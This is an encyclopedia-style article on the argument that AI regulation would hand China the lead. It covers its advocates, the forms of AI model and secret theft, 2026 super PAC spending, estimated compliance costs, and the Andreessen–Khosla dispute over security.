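# The China argument against AI regulation and its treatment of theft

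## The advocates and the kinds of theft in dispute

The China argument against AI regulation, or race argument, is the claim that legal limits on artificial intelligence (AI) would slow American developers and let China take the lead, so the United States should reject them. Venture capitalists and technology enthusiasts in Silicon Valley have made this argument since 2023. Many of them give little weight to the possibility that China could also catch up by taking American AI without permission. Some say the secrets have already been taken, others say a stolen model is worth little, and others say the most visible kind of copying is not theft.

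These positions seem to conflict. If Chinese dominance in AI is the worst outcome, keeping American AI out of Chinese hands seems an urgent job for government. An obvious tool is a security rule, a legal duty on AI developers to protect their models and secrets against theft. But a security rule is also a regulation, so anyone who makes the race argument has one reason to want it and another to oppose it. Some further belief may make the two positions consistent. For instance, someone who thinks that no affordable precaution would keep Chinese spies out can oppose a costly rule against theft without contradiction, provided that the belief is true.

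### Who the advocates are

The best-known advocates are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Andreessen set out his views in two essays in 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, which a16z published that June, he dismissed four common fears about AI, that it will kill everyone, ruin society, destroy jobs or deepen inequality. He accepted a fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things, but thought that existing criminal law and defensive uses of AI could deal with it. He then argued that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance", and Guzman (2023) reported the essay's parting words on China as "We win, they lose." According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wanted companies large and small to build AI aggressively, open-source AI to spread without barriers, and big companies not to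 achieve regulatory capture, meaning rules that shelter them from competitors.

The labels come from the second essay, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which defined accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". His case for techno-optimism, the wider outlook behind it, was that growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology. Because populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he wrote, only technology can sustain growth forever, and more of it can solve any material problem. He concluded that any slowdown in AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented, and he called such deaths "a form of murder". The manifesto never names China, but it warns that technologically weak democracies lose to "their autocratic rivals". Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen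 says* criticized him at the time for ignoring or belittling evidence that technologies have done social and economic harm.

In the dispute over China, an accelerationist is someone who wants companies to develop AI as fast as possible under few legal limits. The word is not an insult; Andreessen uses it to describe himself.

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement that began among pseudonymous Twitter accounts in 2022, held this position before Andreessen published his manifesto. Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out an early version in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, published in a newsletter that July. ("Beff Jezos" is the pen name of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who once worked on quantum computing at Google.) They argue from thermodynamics that the universe favors arrangements of matter that capture more energy and put it to use, and that life, intelligence and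 capitalism are all examples. They also argue that markets with a great variety of competitors adapt better than any central authority, so heavy regulation slows the process by reducing variety. Andreessen put Jezos and bayeslord at the top of his manifesto's list of "patron saints", and he and Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, have added "e/acc" to their social media profiles.

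The two doctrines still differ in their loyalties, which matters for the China argument. Andreessen wants America and its allies to be strong, and insists that the machines work for people. Jezos and bayeslord profess no special loyalty to biological life, let alone to a country, so a person can share their accelerationism without caring which country wins a race. They mention the Chinese Communist Party once, as an example of total surveillance that would still fail to steer a society.

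Y Combinator, which funds and coaches very young companies, counts among the advocates mainly because it defends open models. WIRED reported in the summer of 2026 that the firm had joined more than 200 startups in a letter urging the Trump administration not to impose an outright ban on open-weight models, including Chinese ones. The same article quotes two investors with similar views. Bill Gurley of the venture firm Benchmark Capital wants to let "the free market work", and Chamath Palihapitiya, a host of the *All-In* podcast, accused the big AI companies of using a "China boogeyman" to trick the government into protecting their business.

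The advocates are split over China's success in open models. a16z regards it as a problem for the United States. The firm said that 80% of developers working with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and called the situation "troubling". Anjney Midha, one of its general partners, told a conference in Riyadh in October 2025 that open-source AI was "really China's game right now" (Fortune, 2025). Gurley worries about Washington instead. *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) describes a speech in which he credited Silicon Valley's success to its distance from the capital. When OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for controls on Chinese competitors in 2025, Gurley replied that American AI companies should stop "begging for protection from competition" (quoted in Malik, 2025). Quotewise, a collection of quotations, also attributes to him, without a date, the view that the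 world is better off if the most disruptive language model is foreign and open than if it is domestic and proprietary.

The charge of inconsistency, if it holds at all, does not hold against everyone. It fits Andreessen best, since he has called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of all. In the remarks above, Gurley and Palihapitiya object to other people using China as a reason for restrictions. They do not make the race argument themselves there, so those remarks do not make their view of theft inconsistent, whatever its other faults.

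The people on the other side want powerful AI contained. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the most prominent of them in the industry. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, he called in July 2026 for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on the chips and copying techniques that help China build powerful models, but he did not back a blanket ban on open models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models.

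### What can leave a company, and what the taker still lacks

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives better answers. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model.

Some companies release the file and others keep it private. Lambert (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, gives the standard distinctions. An open-weight model, such as Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot AI's Kimi, is one whose weights anyone may download and run. Strictly, an "open source" model also comes with its training data and code, although people in this debate often use the two terms interchangeably. Closed models such as Claude and GPT stay on servers that their owners control, and customers use them through an application programming interface (API), which receives questions and returns answers. The makers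 of open-weight models have already given the weights away, so the dispute about theft concerns closed models.

There are three ways to acquire a capability without the consent of the company that built it: weight theft, trade-secret theft and distillation. Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) is a useful guide to them. Toner leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

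**Weight theft** means taking a closed model's weights, by breaking into a network or through an insider. Toner estimates that the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes smuggling it out hard but possible. The thief gets all of the model's capabilities without the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. The thief can also modify the model and build on it, or query it without limit and train other models on the answers.

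A thief who steals the file still needs computers to run the model. Scientific American reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled its own model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. A thief who hoped to serve millions of customers would face the same shortage, but it would matter much less to an intelligence service that wanted to run a modest number of copies for hacking. The thief also lacks the staff and most of the know-how that produced the model. When the victim releases a better one, the thief must either steal again or work out how to improve the old one.

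**Trade-secret theft** covers the training methods, code, data and chip designs used to build models. Toner points out that the secret behind a training method may fit into a few sentences, perhaps one, which a spy could copy from a messaging system. Researchers also take such knowledge with them when they change employers, so it is far harder to guard than a file of several terabytes. A rival who learns a method can apply it to every later model, so a secret can stay useful longer than stolen weights. But the rival still has to do the training with its own chips, data and engineers. Stolen chip designs are of limited use without access to a leading-edge factory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC runs most of those.

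Most of the recorded cases are of this kind. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google employee, of taking large volumes of confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. His was the first conviction on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading American developers. Toner does not attribute the OpenAI or Mercor intrusions to China, and none of her three examples involves the weights of a frontier model. The examples show that American AI companies are vulnerable to theft, but not that China has a copy of any leading model.

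In **distillation**, a developer puts many questions to a strong model (the teacher), collects the answers, and trains another model (the student) on them. This requires no break-in. Google researchers introduced the technique in 2015, and companies routinely apply it to their own products; Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way. The dispute is over competitors who distill a closed model in violation of its owner's terms of service. Anthropic reported in 2026 that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts to do so.

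The taker gets training data that would otherwise be slow and expensive to produce. Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, from another venture firm, explains where the saving comes from. Developers first pre-train a general base model, then post-train it to write code, reason and use tools. Working out how to post-train well is expensive, and a developer can replace part of that work more cheaply by training on a strong teacher's examples. The taker never holds the teacher's weights. It still needs a capable base model, chips to train and run the student, and people who know which questions to ask, and it has to collect new answers when a better teacher appears. Toner thinks that distillation gives Chinese companies at least some benefit, but that it isn't possible to tell how much from public information. She doubts that it is the main reason they follow so closely behind American ones.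 Sequoia also credits Chinese developers with first-rate researchers and strong base models of their own.

### Three claims that pass for one

To say that an advocate "minimizes" Chinese theft can mean several things, and evidence against one of them may leave the others untouched.

The futility argument is that China will obtain American AI secrets whatever anyone does, so secrecy is pointless. Andreessen came close to it in a March 2024 post about OpenAI, when he wrote that he assumed American AI developers were "fully penetrated" (Fortune, 2024). His better-known 2023 remark that the AI "cat" is out of the bag is weaker evidence that he holds this view. He was arguing against banning AI because the basic methods are in free courses and published papers, but a frontier developer could still have secrets worth guarding. Whether good security can keep a determined state out is an empirical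 question.

A second claim is that theft happens but matters little. It usually rests on the diffusion argument, which holds that the country whose AI the world adopts will win the race, regardless of who keeps the best model secret. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that a16z and Y Combinator signed, says that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem rather than on "one frontier AI model." The letter does not conclude that the theft of a frontier model would be unimportant. A reader can accept its premise without drawing that conclusion, because a stolen model could matter a great deal for espionage or war even if it never won a customer.

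The third claim concerns only whether distillation counts as theft. The signers of the same letter asked policymakers not to confuse distillation, which they called a widely used technique, with misappropriation. They also conceded that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" raise legitimate concerns. The claim does not defend stealing a file of weights, and evidence about how much distillation takes place would not refute it, because the disagreement is over law and fairness.

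No leading advocate appears to have said outright that theft is unlikely, though that would be the simplest way to play it down. Andreessen assumes the reverse, and the signers of the open-weights letter gave the fact that closed models "can be breached" as a reason not to rely on them alone. On this point the accelerationists agree with some of the people most alarmed about Chinese espionage. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on the security of AI research, describes every American frontier developer as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated" (referring to the Chinese Communist Party) and treats this as something the country cannot allow to continue.

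## The argument that regulation would hand the lead to China

Advocates of the race argument seldom write it out step by step, but their essays, policy papers and campaign statements supply four premises:

1. A lead in AI decides which country will be strongest economically and militarily.
2. Regulation slows American AI developers.
3. China would not slow down to match.
4. What America would lose by falling behind outweighs whatever the regulation protects.

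The conclusion is that the United States should reject the regulation, and it depends on all four premises. Someone who thinks Chinese dominance would be a catastrophe can still support a particular law if it would hardly slow anyone, and much of the useful disagreement is about how much the law would slow AI development.

### The premises in the advocates' own texts

In *The Little Tech Agenda*, their firm's political program, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) argued that America led the twentieth century in technology, economic output and military power, and that each strengthens the other two. Technology equips the economy and the armed forces, growth pays for research and weapons, and military dominance deters enemies who could destroy the country's technology and economy. If they are right, a country that loses its technological lead will eventually lose its economic and military lead too.

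Andreessen himself focused on what China would do with the lead. In his June 2023 essay, according to the excerpts in buchman.co.il's *Why AI Will Save the World*, he called China's AI program "probably the scariest" risk of all because, he said, the Communist Party did not intend to confine its plans to China. Guzman reported that he wanted companies, scientists and governments to drive Western AI to "absolute global dominance". The essay's phrase "We win, they lose" refers to this contest between the West and China.

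He described the danger more concretely a month later on Joe Rogan's podcast (Mollman, 2023, *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. 'go very differently'*). He said that China's leaders see AI as a way to control their own population and that they sell the same tools abroad. Many countries have built 5G networks with Chinese equipment and can run Chinese surveillance systems on them, which are pitched to presidents and prime ministers as a way to control the public better. By June 2025 he was calling AI a "two-horse race" equivalent to the Cold War. In an interview that Awesome Capital (2025) reposted, he also predicted that AI would become the "control layer" for education, medicine, transport and law.

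The argument that regulation slows American developers begins with startups. Andreessen and Horowitz call startups the vanguard of American technology and say bad government policy is the greatest threat to them. They mean regulatory capture, which they say ends in stagnation.

Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, made this argument about state AI laws in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (2025). He warned that a handful of states could pass conflicting laws about how developers build models. A large platform may have hundreds or thousands of lawyers to deal with them, but some startups have none, and engineers who rework a product to comply with one state's law have less time to improve it. American products would then be worse or arrive later, and users would "simply get their AI products from other countries", possibly China. Perault pointed out that Texas and California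 did not set America's policy in the space race, and concluded that Congress should make any rules about building models, while states police harmful conduct within their borders.

A month later a16z made its case to the White House, which was drafting a national AI Action Plan. In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) asked the government to punish harmful uses of AI rather than regulate model development. They argued that no law dictates how to build a computer, but using one to hurt somebody is illegal, and that AI should be treated the same way. Otherwise, they said, America risked losing its lead, particularly to China. They cited DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, as a warning of what happens when a country neglects competitiveness.

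DeepSeek's success is weak evidence that regulation would hand the lead to China. When R1 came out, neither California nor New York had passed a safety law for frontier developers, so no such law can have helped DeepSeek catch up. Its success does show that the American lead is not secure, which makes any real slowdown more damaging.

The advocates argue less for the claim that China would carry on whatever America did. Andreessen infers it from the Chinese Communist Party's ambitions. In support of the final premise, that losing the lead would outweigh the benefits of regulation, he told Rogan that American debates about AI were "interesting and maybe important", but that what kind of world people will live in fifty years from now was a bigger question.

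In the same interview, Andreessen remarked on how well mentioning China works in Washington. He said he could have two conversations with the same official. In the first, the government hated the technology companies and wanted to damage them, but once he mentioned China, the official would want American companies to succeed. He said he hoped people would start to think beyond their own borders. His account of these conversations would be just as natural from someone who believes the argument as from a lobbyist who uses it because it works, so a critic who sees it as a tactic is inferring his motive.

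### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, a super PAC that makes this argument, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in backing from a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and others. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*, the group promised to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority", along with the politicians who supported them. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at a16z, introduced it by saying "this is also a race with China", as quoted in CryptoSlate's *AI coalition launches $100M SuperPAC to shape US tech policy*.

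The group wanted a single national framework in place of state laws. Earlier in 2025, a16z and OpenAI had supported a similar measure, a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which the House passed but the Senate struck out.

The super PAC Leading the Future chose Alex Bores as its first target. Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for Congress, had co-written the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill. In November 2025, the PAC's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, said that bills like his would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership," according to Newsio's *AI industry-backed super PAC targets New York Democrat* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) reported that by February the PAC had raised more than $125 million and had put $1 million into an advertisement against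 Bores. The advertisement attacked his past work at Palantir, which one of the PAC's backers co-founded.

The June 2026 primary was the most expensive House primary of the cycle. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Bores, while Public First, a rival network with significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, but Leading the Future gained little on policy. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that Lasher had also sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on new data centers. He later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

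The PAC's position then weakened. Andreessen, Horowitz, and Brockman with his wife had given $25 million apiece, according to Sataua (2026) in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the PAC had received no new donations in the previous quarter. Brockman had withdrawn a further $25 million after protests from OpenAI staff, and an aide to Conway said that Conway regretted giving. The PAC and its affiliates had spent $28.4 million and still held over $20 million. Together, this is less than half of the reported $125 million, so much of that money either went to something other than candidates or never arrived. Some of the late spending had little to do with the original mission, such as the $200,000 that supported Nathaniel Moran, a congressman who had co-sponsored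 the AI Kill Switch Act.

Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly in safe seats. The biggest spending was on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who received $4.8 million in support from Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied PAC. She lost by 51.1% to 46.7% to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Aaron Flint, whom the Republican arm supported in Montana, conceded. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whom the PAC supported, kept his seat. Democrats won control of Congress, and the PAC had just over $20 million left.

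A win rate would overstate the PAC's influence, because a candidate in a safe seat wins with or without its help. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) therefore separated safe seats from competitive ones and found that most of the money crypto and AI super PACs spent in competitive races went to losing candidates.

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the industry's retreat to public anger over data centers and fear for jobs, and on election day voters rejected AI data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The PAC had tried to make supporting regulation dangerous for politicians, and it failed. Voters were not deciding whether regulation would hand the lead to China, so that question depends on other evidence.

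### What the safety bills would cost a frontier developer

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a late 2025 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, is the most explicit attempt to estimate the slowdown from regulation. Alexander looked at the RAISE Act, California's SB 53, and the policy writer Dean Ball's proposal for a federal safety law that would override state ones. All three place roughly the same requirements on the largest developers. Developers must publish a safety policy and what their models may and may not do, and they must not retaliate against whistleblowers. They must also test whether a model could attack critical infrastructure or help make biological weapons, and tell the government if it could.

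The tests are the main direct expense. Alexander estimated that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that run similar tests, have annual budgets of about $5 million and $15 million. He assumed a big company would spend $25 million because it pays higher salaries. He expected OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6, to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People who work at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for the demands he expected next, outside audits and chips that report their location.

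He put America's advantage in total computing power at about ten to one. If each American training run costs 2% more, the same budget buys about 2% less training, and the advantage falls to about 9.8 to one.

A lead in a race is more naturally measured in time. Alexander treats a tenfold advantage in computing power as worth one to two years. If progress grows with the logarithm of computing power, a 2% loss shortens that lead by log(1.02)/log(10), or a little under 1%, which is three to six days.

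This estimate is rough, and its weakest part is the 1% for complexity and delay, which rests on conversations with a few unnamed employees. Delay also differs from a monetary cost, because a company that must hold back a finished model for two months loses that time however many chips it owns. None of the duties on Alexander's list requires a developer to wait for permission, but a stricter law might, and his method would then badly understate the damage.

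Alexander also assumes that a lead in computing power gives a proportionate lead in models. That now looks less certain, because Moonshot AI's model of July 2026 beat closed American ones on some benchmarks even though Chinese companies own only an estimated 5% of the world's AI computing capacity. *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) cites that estimate, which comes from the research group Epoch AI. If the true lead is a matter of months, America has less room for delay than Alexander supposed, though still enough for a few days.

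Alexander considered what would happen if each such law raised costs by 10%, ten times his estimate, and lawmakers passed ten of them. Costs would multiply by about 2.6, cutting a tenfold advantage to less than fourfold, and he accepted that burdens on this scale could decide a close race. But he thought chip exports mattered far more to the American lead than laws like SB 53. He cited projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that in 2026 America would add 31 times as much computing power as China if nobody smuggled chips, 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington allowed direct sales of advanced chips. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser at the time, opposed safety regulation and also worked to loosen the export controls. By September 2026, according to Hyams, the administration had reopened sales of Nvidia's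 AI chips to China.

Some laws do more harm, and Alexander's example is the Colorado AI Act of 2024. It requires institutions that use AI to make decisions about people to assess it every year for discrimination, notify everyone affected, and let them appeal. Schools, hospitals and small businesses bear the burden, and some may decide not to use AI at all. Having more chips doesn't make up for that. Alexander also thinks China hopes to win by putting slightly weaker models to work in factories, schools and drones, so slow adoption is the kind of delay that would hurt America most. The premise that regulation slows America is therefore plausible for a law like Colorado's, but close to false for the safety laws that Leading the Future fought hardest.

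### Startups and fifty state laws

a16z's main reply to estimates like Alexander's is that the burden falls on companies with no lawyer. An average cost of 2% could still ruin such companies, but whether they bear the burden depends on whom the laws cover.

SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model using computing power above a very high threshold and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. Smaller companies that train such models have lighter duties. New York's legislature first set the threshold at $100 million spent on computing power for training, but amendments from Hochul's deal with lawmakers replaced this with the same $500 million revenue test. Colorado's act, as the legislature passed it, excused organizations with fewer than fifty employees from some of the paperwork, on certain conditions, but still covered many small companies.

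a16z distrusts lines of this kind. In a16z's *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-Based Thresholds*, the firm argues that limits based on computing power or training cost fail to separate small companies from large ones, because anyone who wants to build a successful model has to spend heavily on it. Revenue is a better test, in its view. Perault told Lawfare that AI startups sometimes receive very large investments right at the beginning, which makes size hard to define. These are good objections to New York's original bill. They are poor objections to the final versions of the two safety laws, which use the test that a16z prefers.

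The firm's deeper objection is that such laws regulate the development of AI when they should regulate its use. No exemption would resolve this objection, but it concerns how to regulate AI and doesn't show that the laws would slow anyone down.

The term "startup" is also somewhat ambiguous. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote that every recent cutting-edge AI product had come from startups and none from the big incumbents. This makes sense only if OpenAI and Anthropic are startups, and Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) values each at close to $1 trillion. A law that covers only companies of that size would cover the leaders in the race, but they are also the companies that can most easily pay.

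The complaint about fifty state laws is stronger. The industry says that fifty regimes would slow development and give China an edge, as Stan (2026) reported in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*. Filing the same reporting form in ten states costs a developer little more than filing it in one, but complying with ten different definitions of a dangerous model could cost a great deal. Alexander's estimate covers a few similar bills and leaves out the cost of differing definitions.

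But this is an argument for a single federal law, which could be strict. Ball's proposal would have overridden state laws and kept the safety duties. Accounts differ on what Leading the Future wanted in place of state law. In Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026), Vlasto called for a "strong and smart national regulatory framework" that "wins the race against China". Hashim and Irwin say the PAC wanted to override state laws without an equivalent federal standard. If they are right, the PAC was using the complaint about inconsistent rules to avoid most regulation.

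Nobody seems to know what a patchwork of state laws would cost. In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) complain that judges who must weigh a state law's benefits against its burden on commerce elsewhere "almost never have the data" to do this well. The same lack of data weakens a16z's own claim that the burden is heavy enough to affect the contest with China.

### China's own rules

China regulates AI a good deal. Hyams lists controls dating back to 2021, including rules to protect children, restrictions on deepfakes, and a court ruling that companies may not replace workers with AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, argued that AI threatened party rule and called for tighter control. The Chinese government has also treated its technology companies much more harshly than any American regulator has. Jacobin's *The New Cold War Is an Alibi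 for Tech Elites' Impunity* (2026) recounts how the government blocked a $37 billion stock offering after the Alibaba founder Jack Ma criticized financial regulators in 2020, then began a crackdown that erased $2 trillion of the industry's value.

So China does regulate its technology industry. But most of these rules concern the uses of AI or the power of large companies, and a government can enforce them strictly while urging developers to train stronger models. They resemble the regulation of uses that a16z says it would accept. The crackdown also counts against the advocates' argument, since DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did well after it. This evidence isn't decisive, because the crackdown fell mostly on e-commerce and finance, and Chinese AI might have done even better without it.

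The argument assumes both that China regulates AI lightly and that it would keep its pace if America slowed. Hyams disputes the second assumption. He says that much of the progress at Chinese companies comes from distilling American models, so they advance at roughly the American pace and would probably slow down too. That depends on how much distillation contributes, and Toner, as the previous section reported, doubts that it is the main reason Chinese developers follow so closely. If she is right, an American pause would remove one source of Chinese progress but leave the researchers, chips and domestic know-how in place, and the argument's advocates would be mostly correct that China would continue.

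The race argument matters most for proposals to stop AI development altogether. It would be a good objection to a unilateral American halt, but few people propose one. According to Alexander, most people who want a pause want one that binds both the US and China. Even Pause AI, the most radical group he discusses, asks for a treaty that China would have to sign. Publishing a safety policy and testing for biological weapons don't require China to do the same. Alexander suggests that if the US took safety seriously, it might even strengthen the Chinese officials who want more of it, though he offers little evidence for this.

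### The charge that the race is a shield

Some critics think the argument is insincere. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed, calls it "a self-serving con" by people with money in AI. He is involved in the dispute himself, as a board member of Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that spent $1.2 million against candidates Leading the Future supported. The Jacobin article makes a more historical case. During the first Trump administration, much of Silicon Valley worried that sanctions on Chinese companies would hurt its own growth, and chip companies later lobbied against export controls. According to the article, the industry came to support a new Cold War once the idea offered "crucial insulation from democracy".

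The change of heart may suggest self-interest, but Chinese AI also improved a great deal over those years, which could have changed an honest person's mind. The article's list of converts includes Dario Amodei, who draws the opposite conclusion about regulation. People can believe in the race without favoring deregulation, so the belief can't be only an excuse for it. The argument may also be correct even if the people making it stand to benefit.

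The best answer to critics of the China argument concerns the future. *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race*, an open letter from deeplearning.ai, argues that China's active open-weight community and its push in chip design and manufacturing give it a path to overtake the United States, and that democracies should remove obstacles while they still lead. Alexander partly agrees. He concedes that heavier safety laws may come, perhaps in the 2030s, when China may have solved its chip shortage and America can no longer rely on its advantage in computing power. An accelerationist could therefore reasonably oppose today's laws, even though they cost little, to prevent more expensive ones later. Alexander objects that the advocates don't say this and instead tell the public that the existing bills are already a serious threat.

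It also matters how the final premise compares the two sides. Let L be the harm if China takes the lead, B the benefit of a given law, and Δp the amount by which the law raises the chance that China takes the lead. The race argument succeeds against that law only if

Δp × L > B.

Andreessen may be right that the loss would be enormous if China took the lead. But if a law delays American developers by less than a week, it barely raises the chance of that loss, so its benefits don't have to be large to justify it. Alexander thinks a law that halved the chance of a near-term AI disaster for 1% of training costs would probably be worth it, partly because a disaster would provoke much harsher regulation, as the September 11 attacks did for aviation. Some rules could even lower the chance that China takes the lead. SB 53 makes large developers report how they protect unreleased model weights, and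 a law that keeps those weights away from Chinese spies would help America stay ahead.

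## The claim that the secrets are already lost

Andreessen and Horowitz are the main sources of the futility argument, the claim that China will get American AI secrets no matter what anyone does. Andreessen made his best-known statement of it during a dispute over a different subject.

### The exchange between Andreessen and Khosla

At the start of March 2024, Elon Musk had just sued OpenAI, alleging that it had broken its founding agreement. Vinod Khosla, a venture capitalist whose firm had invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019, defended the company on X. Confino (2024), in *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*, reports that Andreessen then accused Khosla of "lobbying to ban open source". Khosla replied, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?", referring to the secret wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. He said that AI was even more serious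 for national security, and that America was in a "tech economic war with China" that it had to win.

Andreessen answered the next day by accepting the comparison for the sake of argument. If AI in 2024 is like atomic technology in 1943, and the danger is the Chinese Communist Party getting hold of it, he argued, then OpenAI should have the security the Manhattan Project had, including security clearances, constant internal surveillance and armed guards. Instead, he saw "the security equivalent of swiss cheese". He wrote that Chinese agents could get in by methods as simple as bribing the cleaners, and he assumed that all such companies were "fully penetrated" and that China was getting "nightly downloads" of their research and code. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the 'security equivalent of swiss cheese'* (Hetzner, 2024) quotes his conclusion that "OpenAI must be immediately nationalized."

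He then replied to himself, "Of course every part of this is absurd." He wrote that AI "isn't nukes, it's math", that companies of all sizes, independent developers and open-source communities should be free to work on it, and that the government should not nationalize anyone, openly or in effect. According to Hetzner, he was mocking OpenAI's turn to closed development and people like Khosla, whom he called "AI authoritarians".

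This is a reduction to absurdity, an argument that rejects an opponent's premise by showing that it leads to something nobody can accept. If AI is like the bomb, it needs the kind of security the bomb had. Private companies don't provide that, so the state must take them over. Since that would be absurd, AI is not like the bomb.

The weak step in the argument is from poor security to nationalization. Governments have long required defense contractors to protect secret designs without owning the contractors. Khosla made much the same point when he wrote that national cyber protection should be "given and required" for the most advanced AI, so he could keep his comparison and still reject nationalization.

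It would be wrong to quote the line about nationalization as Andreessen's own view. The line about penetration is harder to interpret. "Every part of this" seems to include it, but the objections he then listed concern what AI is and who should control it, not whether the companies are secure. Five weeks earlier, outside any thought experiment, he told the economist Tyler Cowen in Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024) that it is "very easy to steal software code from a company" and gave the same example of the cleaners. He probably believes that theft is easy, even if the nightly downloads were an exaggeration.

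He puts the risk of theft about as high as anyone could. His critics can fairly complain that he sees a huge security failure but doesn't ask anyone to fix it.

Andreessen did offer Cowen a remedy, which was to publish the code. Hiding a program's code leaves its flaws in place, though programmers used to think it kept attackers from finding them, and anyone who steals the code can then find them. Andreessen argued that it is safer to publish the code and build it to remain secure even when enemies read it. This argument works well for an operating system but badly for a frontier model, because the main danger in losing the weights is that the thief then has the model, and publishing them would give it to everyone.

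Khosla opposed slowing down AI because he considered hostile states a far greater danger, and Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI* reports that he called talk of existential risk "nonsensical". But he wanted the government to require protection against theft. Although he had invested in OpenAI, which would gain from limits on open competitors, his view shows that a person can care deeply about the race, dismiss the fear of an AI catastrophe, and still support a security rule.

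### Horowitz and the Chinese employees

Horowitz thinks that secrecy could never have worked. His firm, a16z, wrote in its summary of the podcast episode *Ben Horowitz* (2026) that Google and OpenAI employ so many Chinese nationals that keeping secrets "was always a delusion". Those are the firm's words and may be blunter than his. Columbia Business School's account of what appears to be the same talk does not mention Chinese employees. In it, Horowitz said that even the Manhattan Project could not prevent espionage, that information now spreads instantly, and that clamping down on AI research would only slow American innovation. He wanted the United States to compete as an open society in which "everybody can contribute".

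Nationality is not evidence of spying. Chinese-born researchers do a great deal of the work at American AI companies, and prosecutors have accused very few of them of anything. People of other nationalities steal secrets too. SAN's *Former Twitter worker found guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia* describes how Ahmad Abouammo, an American citizen, took bribes to pass users' private data to Saudi officials. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Googlers Charged With Stealing Phone Processor Secrets* (2026) reports that prosecutors charged three Iranian nationals in February 2026 with stealing secrets about a Google phone chip. Some alleged thefts involve no foreign government. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that Musk's company xAI sued a former researcher whom it accused of taking secrets to OpenAI.

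The Manhattan Project supports the same conclusion. A ban on Soviet citizens would not have excluded any of the known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. They were Americans and a German-born British subject, Klaus Fuchs.

The Justice Department has already tried something close to suspecting people because of their nationality. Its China Initiative, which began in 2018, looked for Chinese economic espionage and led to cases against academics, several of which failed. The department ended the program in 2022 and acknowledged that the program had created a perception of bias.

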